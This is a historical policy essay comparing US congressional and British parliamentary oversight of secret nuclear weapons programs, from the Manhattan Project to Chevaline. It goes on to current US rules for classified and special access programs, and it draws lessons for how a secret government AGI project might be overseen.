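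Groves was convinced by early December, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris on Wellerstein's 2012 article. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working, though Goudsmit probably told some of them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos that December. He later said he asked to leave a few days after James Chadwick, the mission's head, told him the Germans were not working on a bomb. People often present him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience.

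According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks he was pushed out. Groves was worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home after the war, and it suited Chadwick to remove anyone who was not British. Rotblat also had family in occupied Poland, and he acknowledged that his account left out personal matters. Both explanations could be true, but the reasons for his departure are too unclear to show what other scientists would have done with the same information.

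Secrecy may therefore have kept some scientists at work between December 1944 and May 1945. It cannot explain why they stayed after that, because everyone knew Germany had surrendered. The war against Japan gave them another reason to continue. Groves and his superiors knew the most and did not intend to stop. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. This was a new and much longer-term purpose, and secrecy prevented Congress and the public from debating it.

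### The scientists' warnings

Scientists inside the project tried to raise the question. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb's role after the war would matter far more than its use during it. Albert Einstein wrote to the president to get Szilard an appointment, according to CERN Courier, but Roosevelt died in April.

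In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan could set off an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first. Four senior physicists who advised the Interim Committee, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

On July 17, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected surrender after learning the terms in full. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race. Ord says the petition never reached Truman. While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves was looking for evidence against him and wrote to Churchill's science adviser for help on July 4 (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). The Allies' final public warning to Japan did not mention a new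 weapon.

Secrecy is one reason these efforts failed. The scientists could not go to newspapers or Congress, so they had to rely on officials who were already committed to the project. They also acted late and disagreed among themselves. The FAS report says Oppenheimer and many others thought only the bomb's use on Japan would make the public understand the danger well enough to prevent a nuclear war. An open debate might have led to the same decision.

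Hiding the cost from Congress may have added to the pressure to use the bomb. According to Szilard's recollection of a private conversation, James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. There is no way to tell how much this concern influenced Truman, but officials would have had less need to justify the spending with a result if Congress had knowingly approved it.

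### Ord's lessons, and the limits of the comparison

Based on this history, Ord expects spying to remain effective against AI projects. He estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a project's key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. That would leave a leading project little time to spare for safety, so he argues that safety research has to proceed alongside the work on more powerful systems. His estimate covers how quickly ideas spread, not how quickly a rival could use them. The Soviets had detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 and still needed almost four more years to build one.

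He also thinks excluding the scientists from policy was a large mistake, since they had thought about the consequences longer and harder than the politicians had. He suggests that the government could have commissioned their advice without promising to follow it.

His most troubling example is from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not. But secrecy ruled out external review, and the people who checked the danger also wanted the bomb. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield 5 megatons, but the yield was three times that because they had misjudged one ingredient.

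Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, exists largely as software and comes mostly from private companies. There was also only one Manhattan Project, so generalizing from it is risky. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the history can still provide warnings, even where nobody should copy the policy.

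The criticism applies more to some of these lessons than to others. The estimate that spies saved one to two years depends on uranium supplies and the size of Soviet industry, so it is probably a poor guide to how long an AI secret would last. The unreviewed calculation of 1942 is more relevant, because a small group in any secret project could have to judge a catastrophic risk with no outsider to check its work.

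## 1946–1982: control of nuclear weapons by Congress and Parliament

During the war, seven members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress replaced this arrangement with a permanent committee of 18 members, which had its own staff and a legal right to information. Britain began work on its own bomb in 1947 and set up nothing comparable. Both countries went on building nuclear weapons largely in secret, so comparing them gives some idea of how much difference a strong committee makes.

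### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. President Truman asked Congress to pass it, then privately withdrew his support in late 1945 because it limited his power to dismiss the people in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. This account comes from *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report on whether the atomic committee could be a model for overseeing intelligence.

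The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the bomb from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could soon make enough for a bomb. The armed services could object to the commission's decisions, and the president settled any dispute. The commission also needed his consent at least once a year to produce bombs. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, the act contains nothing about the use of nuclear weapons, though people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch them.

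The act also created a new kind of secret, Restricted Data. The term covers "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except for data that the commission decides it can safely publish. People call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The definition includes information that the government neither owns nor paid for, so in principle a physicist working alone at home could produce Restricted Data. This makes the rule relevant to private AI research. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

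By contrast, an early draft of the bill called for the release of nuclear information "with the utmost liberality", within policies set by the president, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

Congress authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for the commission's work, with no end date. The commission still needed an appropriation each year, but it did not have to ask Congress to renew its programs. The act also let Congress exempt part of the money from normal accounting, so that the commission only had to certify that it had spent that part.

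### What the Joint Committee could do

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party.

The committee had sole jurisdiction over bills on atomic energy, and for most of its existence no other committee except those on appropriations had much influence on the subject. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. It sent matching bills to the House and the Senate, and if the two chambers passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise.

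The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The word "currently" mattered because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while it could still influence them. In 1944, by contrast, Stimson had briefed the leaders of Congress more than a year after Roosevelt approved the plants.

The committee could subpoena witnesses and hire whatever experts it needed. It had about 20 staff on average, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. In 1951 Congress also required the commission to submit its plan to the committee 30 days before sharing restricted atomic data with another country, so that Congress had time to block it. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983, so a new committee could not have this power.

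The committee won at least one serious fight over information. In the mid-1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some material from the committee, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the committee's opposition to him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee made sure his successor shared its view of how to run the commission before approving him.

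Members outside the committee learned much less. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but until he joined the joint committee in 1971 he did not know how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. The military had refused to tell his subcommittee on foreign relations where it kept weapons overseas. The joint committee guarded its exclusive access, which gave it much of its influence over the rest of Congress.

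### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The committee's first major challenge came when the United States detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Truman announced the discovery on September 23. Strauss, then an ordinary member of the commission, sent his colleagues a memo. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that he believed this memo started the debate over what to do next.

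The proposal was to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite a form of hydrogen. The commission expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and thought the chance of making it work was better than even.

The commission first consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of civilian experts that Congress had provided for in the 1946 act. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, and J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. They spoke to the commission and to a State Department official, an intelligence specialist and several senior officers. Their list of the people they consulted includes no member of Congress.

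None of the eight endorsed a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. They argued that the country could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in promising not to build it. All eight recommended declassifying enough information for the government to explain its policy publicly.

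The five commissioners then split. Three of them, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, advised Truman against building the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to try secret diplomacy with the Soviet Union first and, if that failed and the military agreed, to build the bomb and announce the decision. All five agreed that public discussion was unavoidable, necessary and desirable, according to the memo sent with *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949). They thought a general discussion would reveal no secrets, because the basic principles were already well known. They also doubted that the government could hide either decision, because a large program would be too conspicuous and too many people knew about the idea for a refusal to stay secret.

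The Joint Committee wanted the hydrogen bomb. One of its subcommittees had just returned from Los Alamos and Berkeley, enthusiastic about an immediate program. McMahon, now the committee's chairman, evidently knew the opponents' arguments, because he tried to rebut them one by one in a long letter to Truman, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He put the cost at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the Manhattan Project's, and warned that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

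McMahon also wanted to tell the public. He wrote that the people of New York were "entitled to know" that an innocent-looking merchant ship could bring such a bomb into their harbor, and he suggested that Truman explain the danger to the United Nations. So the weapon's leading advocate in Congress and the scientists who opposed it agreed that the government should not settle the question in secret.

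The public found out through a blunder. On November 1, Edwin Johnson, a Colorado senator on the Joint Committee, appeared on a television program about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. He argued that there was not, and to show what scientists might give away under looser rules, he said that they were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Few people seem to have noticed until *The Washington Post* put the story on its front page on November 18. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, doubts that Johnson revealed this on purpose, because the transcript reads like a rambling attempt to win an argument.

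Truman was furious and demanded that the committee stop its leaks. He asked the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and Lilienthal for advice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Their recommendation was to continue toward a hydrogen bomb, though Lilienthal argued against it. On January 31, 1950, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman announced that he had directed the commission to continue its work on the weapon. A secret version of the order also forbade the release of further official information without his approval.

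Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman told him there had been so much talk since the senator's remark that he had no real alternative to going ahead. Wellerstein thinks the leak probably did push Truman into a decision. But the Soviet test and the advice of his own officials also gave him reasons to go ahead, and the leak would have been a convenient explanation to give Lilienthal, who had just lost the argument.

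The Oregon Statesman's *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported that Truman said he alone had made the decision, as commander in chief, and that the Joint Committee then urged "utmost speed". Congress as a whole did not vote on whether to build the weapon, and did not need to, because the 1946 act already authorized the commission's work. But from February 1950 members of Congress knew about the hydrogen bomb program when they voted on the commission's budget, whereas most members in 1944 had voted on funding without knowing about the atomic bomb program.

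The committee was well informed and influential, but its leaders used that influence to press for the weapon. The serious case against it came from the commission and its scientific advisers. McMahon judged the Soviets better than the six scientists did in one respect. They had thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it tested a bomb with hydrogen fuel in 1953. The advisers may still have been right to oppose the American program, since nobody knows how the Soviet government would have answered an offer of mutual restraint.

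### Why Congress abolished the committee

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, then pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs. In the second half of the 1950s it began to make policy itself. The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, thought its essential feature was a "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in atomic energy and wanted more of it. They rejected budget ceilings that excluded projects they favored, and they used legislation to start some projects that the executive opposed.

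Green and Rosenthal concluded that without the committee the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. Supporters could count this as a success, and they also credited the committee with saving the first nuclear submarine despite hostility in the Navy. But a committee that judges itself by a program's growth is poorly placed to consider whether the program should be cut.

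Some members were uneasy about the committee's relationship with the commission. In 1960 Craig Hosmer, a California representative on the committee, complained that the line between its decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". When Symington joined, he was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and had close allies on the committee's staff. Several prominent members represented states with large atomic sites, such as Anderson of New Mexico (Los Alamos) and Henry Jackson of Washington (Hanford), but according to the Congressional Research Service, regional interests seldom divided the committee.

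The criticism that ended the joint committee was mostly about nuclear power stations. By the early 1970s, people worried about reactor safety were pointing out that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory and development work to separate agencies. That October the House assigned another committee to review civilian nuclear programs. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics said it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. The House took away the joint committee's powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it on August 5.

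It is harder to show that the committee neglected its duties on weapons, because so much of that work was secret. But the same arrangement covered both subjects. Other members of Congress knew little about atomic energy, partly because the committee kept the information to itself, so they usually followed its lead. Rival committees might have asked more awkward questions, but more people would also have known the secrets.

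### Britain's decision of January 1947

During the war, Winston Churchill treated Britain's work on the bomb as a matter for the prime minister and kept it secret even within the government. When a colleague suggested in 1944 that he tell the ministers in charge of the armed services, Churchill wrote "I do not agree". In July 1945 he gave Britain's consent to the use of the bomb on Japan without consulting the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers who govern together. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy's introduction to a collection of official papers, describes both decisions.

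Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, set up a committee of ministers on atomic energy called GEN 75. It had good reason to consider a British bomb, because the McMahon act prevented the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped it build the first one. At a meeting in October 1946, Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that Britain could not afford £30 million to £40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and got his way.

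Attlee then took the decision on the weapon itself to a different committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on January 8, 1947. He and five other ministers approved research and development on atomic weapons under special secrecy. Dalton and Cripps, the senior Cabinet members most likely to object to the cost, were not among them. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, their absence was "no coincidence".

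The article defends the decision as essential because a weapon would take years to build and Britain could not count on American protection. It also argues that the meeting only formalized what many people had assumed. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told Parliament that he took it as agreed that "we should make atomic bombs", and nobody challenged him. This is some evidence of consent to the general idea, but it was not a vote, and members could not learn from his remark when the work would start or what it would cost.

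### What Parliament was told

The government disclosed the project 16 months after the GEN 163 meeting, in answer to a question in the House of Commons on May 12, 1948. George Jeger, a Labour member, asked the defense minister, A. V. Alexander, whether Britain was making adequate progress on the most modern weapons. Alexander said Britain was developing all types, "including atomic weapons". Jeger asked for more information, and Alexander refused, saying it would not be in the public interest. The exchange takes up a few lines in Hansard (1948), the official record of debates.

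Other members also kept asking about the bomb, especially Emrys Hughes, a Labour member who opposed it. In April 1948 he asked how spending on the bomb compared with spending on industrial uses. The minister of supply, George Strauss, replied that he could not separate the two because nearly all the research served both purposes (Hansard, 1948). In July 1949 Hughes asked about further spending on the bomb, and Alexander offered to send him a copy of the May 1948 answer (Hansard, 1949). That December Hughes asked whether Britain could now make a bomb, and Strauss would not say. When another member asked how withholding this information served the public interest, Strauss said that governments always withheld information about the development of defense projects (Hansard, 1949).

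The official historian Margaret Gowing wrote that Parliament had neither a say nor an interest in atomic matters, and later historians repeated the claim. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto 2015) disputes it. Roitto found 150 occasions in 1945 and 1946 when members of Parliament referred to atomic energy, and he argues that their questions and debates limited what the government could do. He makes a good case that Parliament was interested, but his study ends in August 1946, before the decision to build the bomb. He also describes how the government moved within a year from an open policy to a secret one. Hughes's later questions suggest that members stayed interested but achieved very little.

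Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Later that month Hughes told the Commons that the government had spent well over £100 million on atomic research without Parliament's knowledge, and asked for more public control. Churchill, who had returned as prime minister in 1951, said he was content to follow the example of Attlee's government. According to the British Academy volume, he had been amazed to discover on his return how successfully Attlee had concealed a budget of £100 million.

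Sir Herbert Williams, a Conservative, disputed that anyone had hidden the money. He said the Ministry of Supply's estimates for that year (its published request to Parliament for funds) contained a sum of "precisely £100 million", which any member could easily have found (Hansard, 1952).

Both men could have been right. Hughes was talking about everything spent so far and Williams about a single year, so they may not have meant the same £100 million. A member who found the sum in the estimates would have known that atomic work was expensive, but not how much of the money was for a bomb, because Strauss had refused to give that figure separately. Another Labour member, Norman Smith, defended both the spending and "the method of presenting it in the Estimates" as in the public interest, which suggests that the presentation was not meant to be especially clear. In 1944 the Americans had hidden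 the purpose of their money behind a vague heading. The British seem to have hidden less, because their estimates showed that the money was for atomic work but not what the work was for.

The two countries differed most clearly over the hydrogen bomb. Truman announced his decision on the day he made it. In the spring and summer of 1954, Churchill's government decided to build a British hydrogen bomb, and it kept the decision secret until it published a defense policy paper in February 1955. This time the full Cabinet discussed the question, and its first meeting on it ended in disarray.

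### Chevaline

In the late 1960s the British government began to consider improving its submarine-launched Polaris missiles, which it had bought from the United States. The Soviet Union was building missile defenses around Moscow, and British planners wanted to be sure their warheads could get through. The upgrade became known as Chevaline. Labour and Conservative governments worked on it through the 1970s without telling Parliament its name or cost.

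They sometimes hinted at it. In June 1979 Francis Pym, the new Conservative defense secretary, told the Commons that the government would continue "the programme to modernise the present Polaris force". In the same exchange, Dennis Canavan, a Labour member, said the Polaris fleet had already cost more than £2 billion and would probably cost at least £3 billion to replace (Hansard 1979). Members were debating the cost of replacing Polaris without knowing how much the government was spending to improve it.

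Pym revealed Chevaline to the Commons on January 24, 1980, and put its cost at about £1 billion, up from an estimate of £175 million in 1972. British prices roughly tripled over those eight years, but inflation alone would have raised the total to only about £525 million. The work was well advanced by the time of the announcement, so no vote could have recovered most of the money.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported on Chevaline in 1982. It found that the ministry had included the costs in the annual defense estimates and accounts in the normal way. But the rules for those documents did not require the ministry to disclose that it was running a project of this size, or that the cost had risen so far above the original estimate. The committee concluded that Parliament needed regular information about major defense projects, and the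 ministry began to provide it.

Officials had followed the rules, and Parliament had still approved the money every year without being able to see what was happening. This finding is more damaging than a broken rule would have been. The need for secrecy from the Soviet Union may have justified hiding how the warheads would get past the defenses around Moscow. It is much harder to see why that need required hiding a large cost increase, though a very large figure might have hinted at how ambitious the upgrade was.

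The government handled the next weapon more openly. On July 15, 1980, Pym told the Commons that Britain would replace Polaris with the American Trident missile (Hansard, 1980). His ministry published a paper explaining the choice and said it had left out only a few of the relevant factors, for security reasons (Ministry of Defence, 1980). In March 2007, 60 years after GEN 163 met, Parliament voted on whether to renew the Trident system.

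### Congress and Parliament on the five questions

| Question | United States, 1946–1977 | Britain, 1947–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the legislature vote knowing what it was paying for? | In outline, including the hydrogen bomb from 1950 | Partly for the atomic bomb after May 1948; not for Chevaline |
| Did anyone outside the executive know enough to judge? | The 18 members of the Joint Committee | Apparently no one in Parliament outside the government |
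| Could they consult staff and experts? | Yes, about 20 staff and outside consultants | No, not on the secret parts |
| Could they change or stop the project? | Yes, but the committee mostly pressed for expansion | In law, by refusing the money |
| When did the government tell the public? | On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision | After 16 months for the atomic bomb; years later for Chevaline |

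The American system did better on every question, and the largest difference was in expertise. Anderson could demand documents, have a specialist read them, and hold up an appointment until he was satisfied, whereas ministers could refuse to answer Hughes's questions. Part of the reason is constitutional, since Congress can reject a president's program and leave him in office. A British government normally controls a majority in the Commons, so members of its own party who vote down its budget risk bringing down the government.

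Sharing secrets with the Joint Committee does not seem to have seriously harmed security. Johnson's broadcast was a leak, but about a week later the commission advised Truman that the general principles of the hydrogen bomb were so well known that discussing them would reveal no secrets. The most damaging spy of the period, Klaus Fuchs, was a cleared scientist. Because damaging leaks may have gone unnoticed, this is weak evidence that 18 legislators and their staff can keep technical secrets. It still counts against the claim that a legislature must either know nothing or reveal everything.

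The committee failed because it lacked independence, and more information would not have corrected this. Its members could serve indefinitely and keep their other committee seats, so those who liked the program had little reason to leave. Congress could have limited their terms or let a second committee see the same material. It could also have required the commission to send the scientists' objections to every member of Congress who voted on the budget. In 1949 the scientists had asked the government to publish enough information for the country to judge.

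## Since 1974: how Congress oversees classified programs

By the time Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, it had created two permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. If a federal agency started a secret AGI project today, either those two committees or the ones that handle the defense budget would probably be the first in Congress to hear of it.

### The Church and Pike inquiries

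For the CIA's first quarter century, a few senior members of Congress supervised it informally. Their briefings were oral, often cursory, and limited to committee leaders and one or two senior aides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Some members preferred this. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who took part in the briefings, told the Senate that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that members hesitated to ask about things they would rather not know.

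In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate and the House opened investigations the next year. Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the Senate investigation, and Representative Otis Pike of New York came to lead the one in the House.

Church's committee interviewed about 800 people. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. For three decades, telegraph companies had also given copies of international telegrams to military codebreakers and later to the National Security Agency (NSA). Presidents of both parties had held office during that time, and most of Congress had known nothing about it.

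Pike's committee looked more closely at spending and concluded that foreign intelligence cost three or four times what Congress had been led to believe. The House voted not to publish his report without the president's approval, but someone leaked it, and The Village Voice printed much of it in February 1976. Officials could then cite the leak as proof that Congress could not keep secrets.

The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Both committees have cleared staff, can subpoena witnesses, and write the bills that authorize the agencies' budgets. Their founding resolutions reserve some seats for members of the armed services and appropriations committees.

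### What the executive must report

The president must keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, the same phrase Congress used for atomic energy in 1946. The duty covers illegal activities, serious failures and significant planned activities. But each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, and then normally has 14 days to notify the committees.

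Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding" and report it to the committees as soon as possible. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, after President Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. A finding cannot approve an operation retroactively or authorize anyone to break the law.

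The president may limit notice of a finding to the Gang of Eight in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". After 180 days he must let all members of the intelligence committees see the finding, unless he explains why he still cannot.

The executive branch also briefs a "Gang of Four", the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on sensitive matters other than covert action. No statute provides for this, but the committees have accepted it. Secrecy News' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* describes a 2009 Congressional Research Service report that found no statutory procedure for letting cleared committee staff see what the leaders had learned. Committee leaders have sometimes shared such notices with all their members.

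These arrangements depend on the executive treating both parties alike. According to CyberScoop, the administration briefed Republicans on military strikes against alleged drug boats and excluded Democrats. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, spoke to reporters about the briefings in October 2025.

Building AGI would not normally be covert action, because training a model does not in itself influence conditions abroad. The statute therefore gives a president no right to tell only eight legislators, the Gang of Eight, about it, although the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents also do this for especially sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert action. Secretly using the finished system to sway a foreign election would be covert action.

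Oversight also depends on which agency does the work. Military activities come under separate rules, which seldom require advance notice, and the defense committees oversee them. Members of Congress have complained that the armed forces avoid the intelligence committees by overusing the label "operational preparation of the environment". AI policy may make these boundaries harder to draw. In October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

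### Special access programs

A secret Defense Department AGI project could well be a special access program. The department developed the F-117 stealth fighter in such a program and did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after it entered service.

Congress passed a law on special access programs in 1987 and strengthened it in 1990. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* provision requires the defense secretary to send the "defense committees" a yearly report with a brief description of each program, its milestones, its past costs and its expected costs for the next several years. For each new program, the Defense Department must provide a justification, an estimate of the total cost and a list of similar programs. It may not start the program until 30 days after notifying the committees. The defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees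 of both chambers, including the appropriations subcommittees on defense, but not the intelligence committees.

The secretary can waive parts of the reports, case by case, if including them would harm national security. The secretary then gives the omitted information and the reason for the waiver only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. This is 8 to 12 people, depending on how many hold two of the posts.

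The waiver does not cover the 30-day rule. On a plain reading, all members of the defense committees should be told of even a waived program before it starts, although the law does not specify what the notice must contain. In practice, fewer members seem to have been told. In 1997 a federal commission on secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported that committee leaders, and occasionally other members and staff, were told about waived programs only orally.

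According to an editors' note in the U.S. Code, the requirement to send the annual reports ended on December 31, 2021, under a law passed five years earlier. The text remains in the code, and it is unclear whether later legislation revived the requirement. The 30-day rule still applies. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence also may not cut off the defense committees' access to classified programs if the committees already had that access when the defense act for 2022 became law.

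Other parts of the government have their own rules. The agency that builds nuclear weapons reports to the defense committees, according to the statute on FindLaw. Under the U.S. Code, most other departments report to the leaders of Congress, the committees responsible for that department, and each chamber's committee on government operations. If the Energy Department ran an AGI project outside its weapons agency, more legislators would therefore be entitled to hear about it than if the Pentagon ran it.

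The fewest members of Congress would be notified of a project that none of these rules covered, such as one run from the White House. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* has required notice only to the Speaker, the House minority leader and the two Senate party leaders. That is four people, fewer than the seven who learned about the atomic bomb in 1944. But the four must be notified at least 30 days before the program starts, and nobody may spend money on it until the four have been briefed.

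### The black budget today

*Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989) divided the black budget into three parts: national intelligence, tactical military intelligence, and the Defense Department's other special access programs. The government now publishes a total for each of the first two, but the special access law does not require a public total for the third, which would probably include a secret weapons program.

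The law requires the government to disclose only the total budget for national intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Defense Department voluntarily publishes the total for military intelligence. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for national intelligence in fiscal year 2025, according to *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The ODNI budget table puts that year's combined national and military total at $101.1 billion.

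For 2026, military intelligence received $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). For 2027, the administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). That matched its request a year earlier, but the military intelligence request rose from $33.6 billion to $50 billion. The only explanation in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* was that the total matched the secretary's strategic priorities. The public cannot tell what the extra $16.4 billion is for, though there is no sign that it is for AGI.

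Members of Congress can learn much more about classified programs than they could in 1944. The intelligence act for 2026 incorporates a classified schedule of authorized spending, which "has the status of law", according to the committees' explanation in the Congressional Record (2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes the same method in the Senate's bill for 2027. The committee says that any senator may read its classified annex. Members may not read it, however. In 2006 The Boston Globe reported that nearly all members of the House had passed up the chance to read that year's version.

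The committees also struggle to get answers. In their explanation in the Congressional Record, they complained that the intelligence agencies had not set up a legally required working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine and had not responded to repeated questions. They also had to demand a list of the people working in a new group under the director of national intelligence, and ask who was paying them.

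### One AGI program in three legal forms

If the Defense Department hired companies to build AGI, what Congress learned about the program would depend on its legal form.

| | Ordinary classified program | Special access program | Waived special access program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Members of the defense committees, through classified budget papers | The same committees, through special notices and reports | The committees' leaders; arguably all members learn that it exists |
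| When | Normally with the yearly budget | At least 30 days before the start | At least 30 days before the start |
| With what staff | Cleared committee staff who need to know | The few committee staff admitted to the program | Perhaps one or two senior aides, or none |
| What they could do | Hold closed hearings, request audits, attach conditions, cut the money | The same, with fewer people to help | Press the secretary privately, or change the budget for reasons they cannot explain to colleagues |

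The most people in Congress would learn about an AGI project if it were an ordinary classified program, but they could learn about it late. If the department already had money under a broad research heading, it might start the project well before the next budget explained its purpose. Developers can train a frontier model in months, so a committee that hears about the project once a year could miss the most important decisions.

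The committees get earlier warning of a special access program, but they don't have to approve it. The program can start 30 days after the notice if nobody replies. Congress could rarely pass a law to block the program in that time, and the president could veto it. The committees would have a better opportunity at the next appropriation, because the department would need their cooperation to get more money.

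The leaders who hear about a waived program would have more power than the Gang of Eight does over a covert action, because they write the defense budget. The chair of an appropriations subcommittee can sometimes stop a program with a phone call. But the chair would have to judge an AGI project almost alone, perhaps without anyone who could interpret a safety test. Members also could not easily threaten to speak out on the House floor, as Representative Engel did in 1945. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their colleagues could punish them for revealing a secret.

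A simpler problem with all three forms is that a truthful description can leave out a program's aim. The special access law requires a "brief description", which might mention "advanced planning software" without saying that the department hoped to match human ability at nearly everything, and a legislator who did not know the field might never ask.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and courts

The Government Accountability Office has cleared auditors who can examine many classified defense programs. Intelligence programs are harder for the office to audit. A 1980 law lets it sue agencies that withhold records, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. After Congress pressed for better access in 2010, the director of national intelligence issued a directive for agencies to cooperate with the auditors, but it still let agencies withhold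 some sensitive material.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and generally have wider access. The defense secretary can stop an investigation by his department's inspector general to protect national security, but must then explain why to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the one at the Defense Department. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued.

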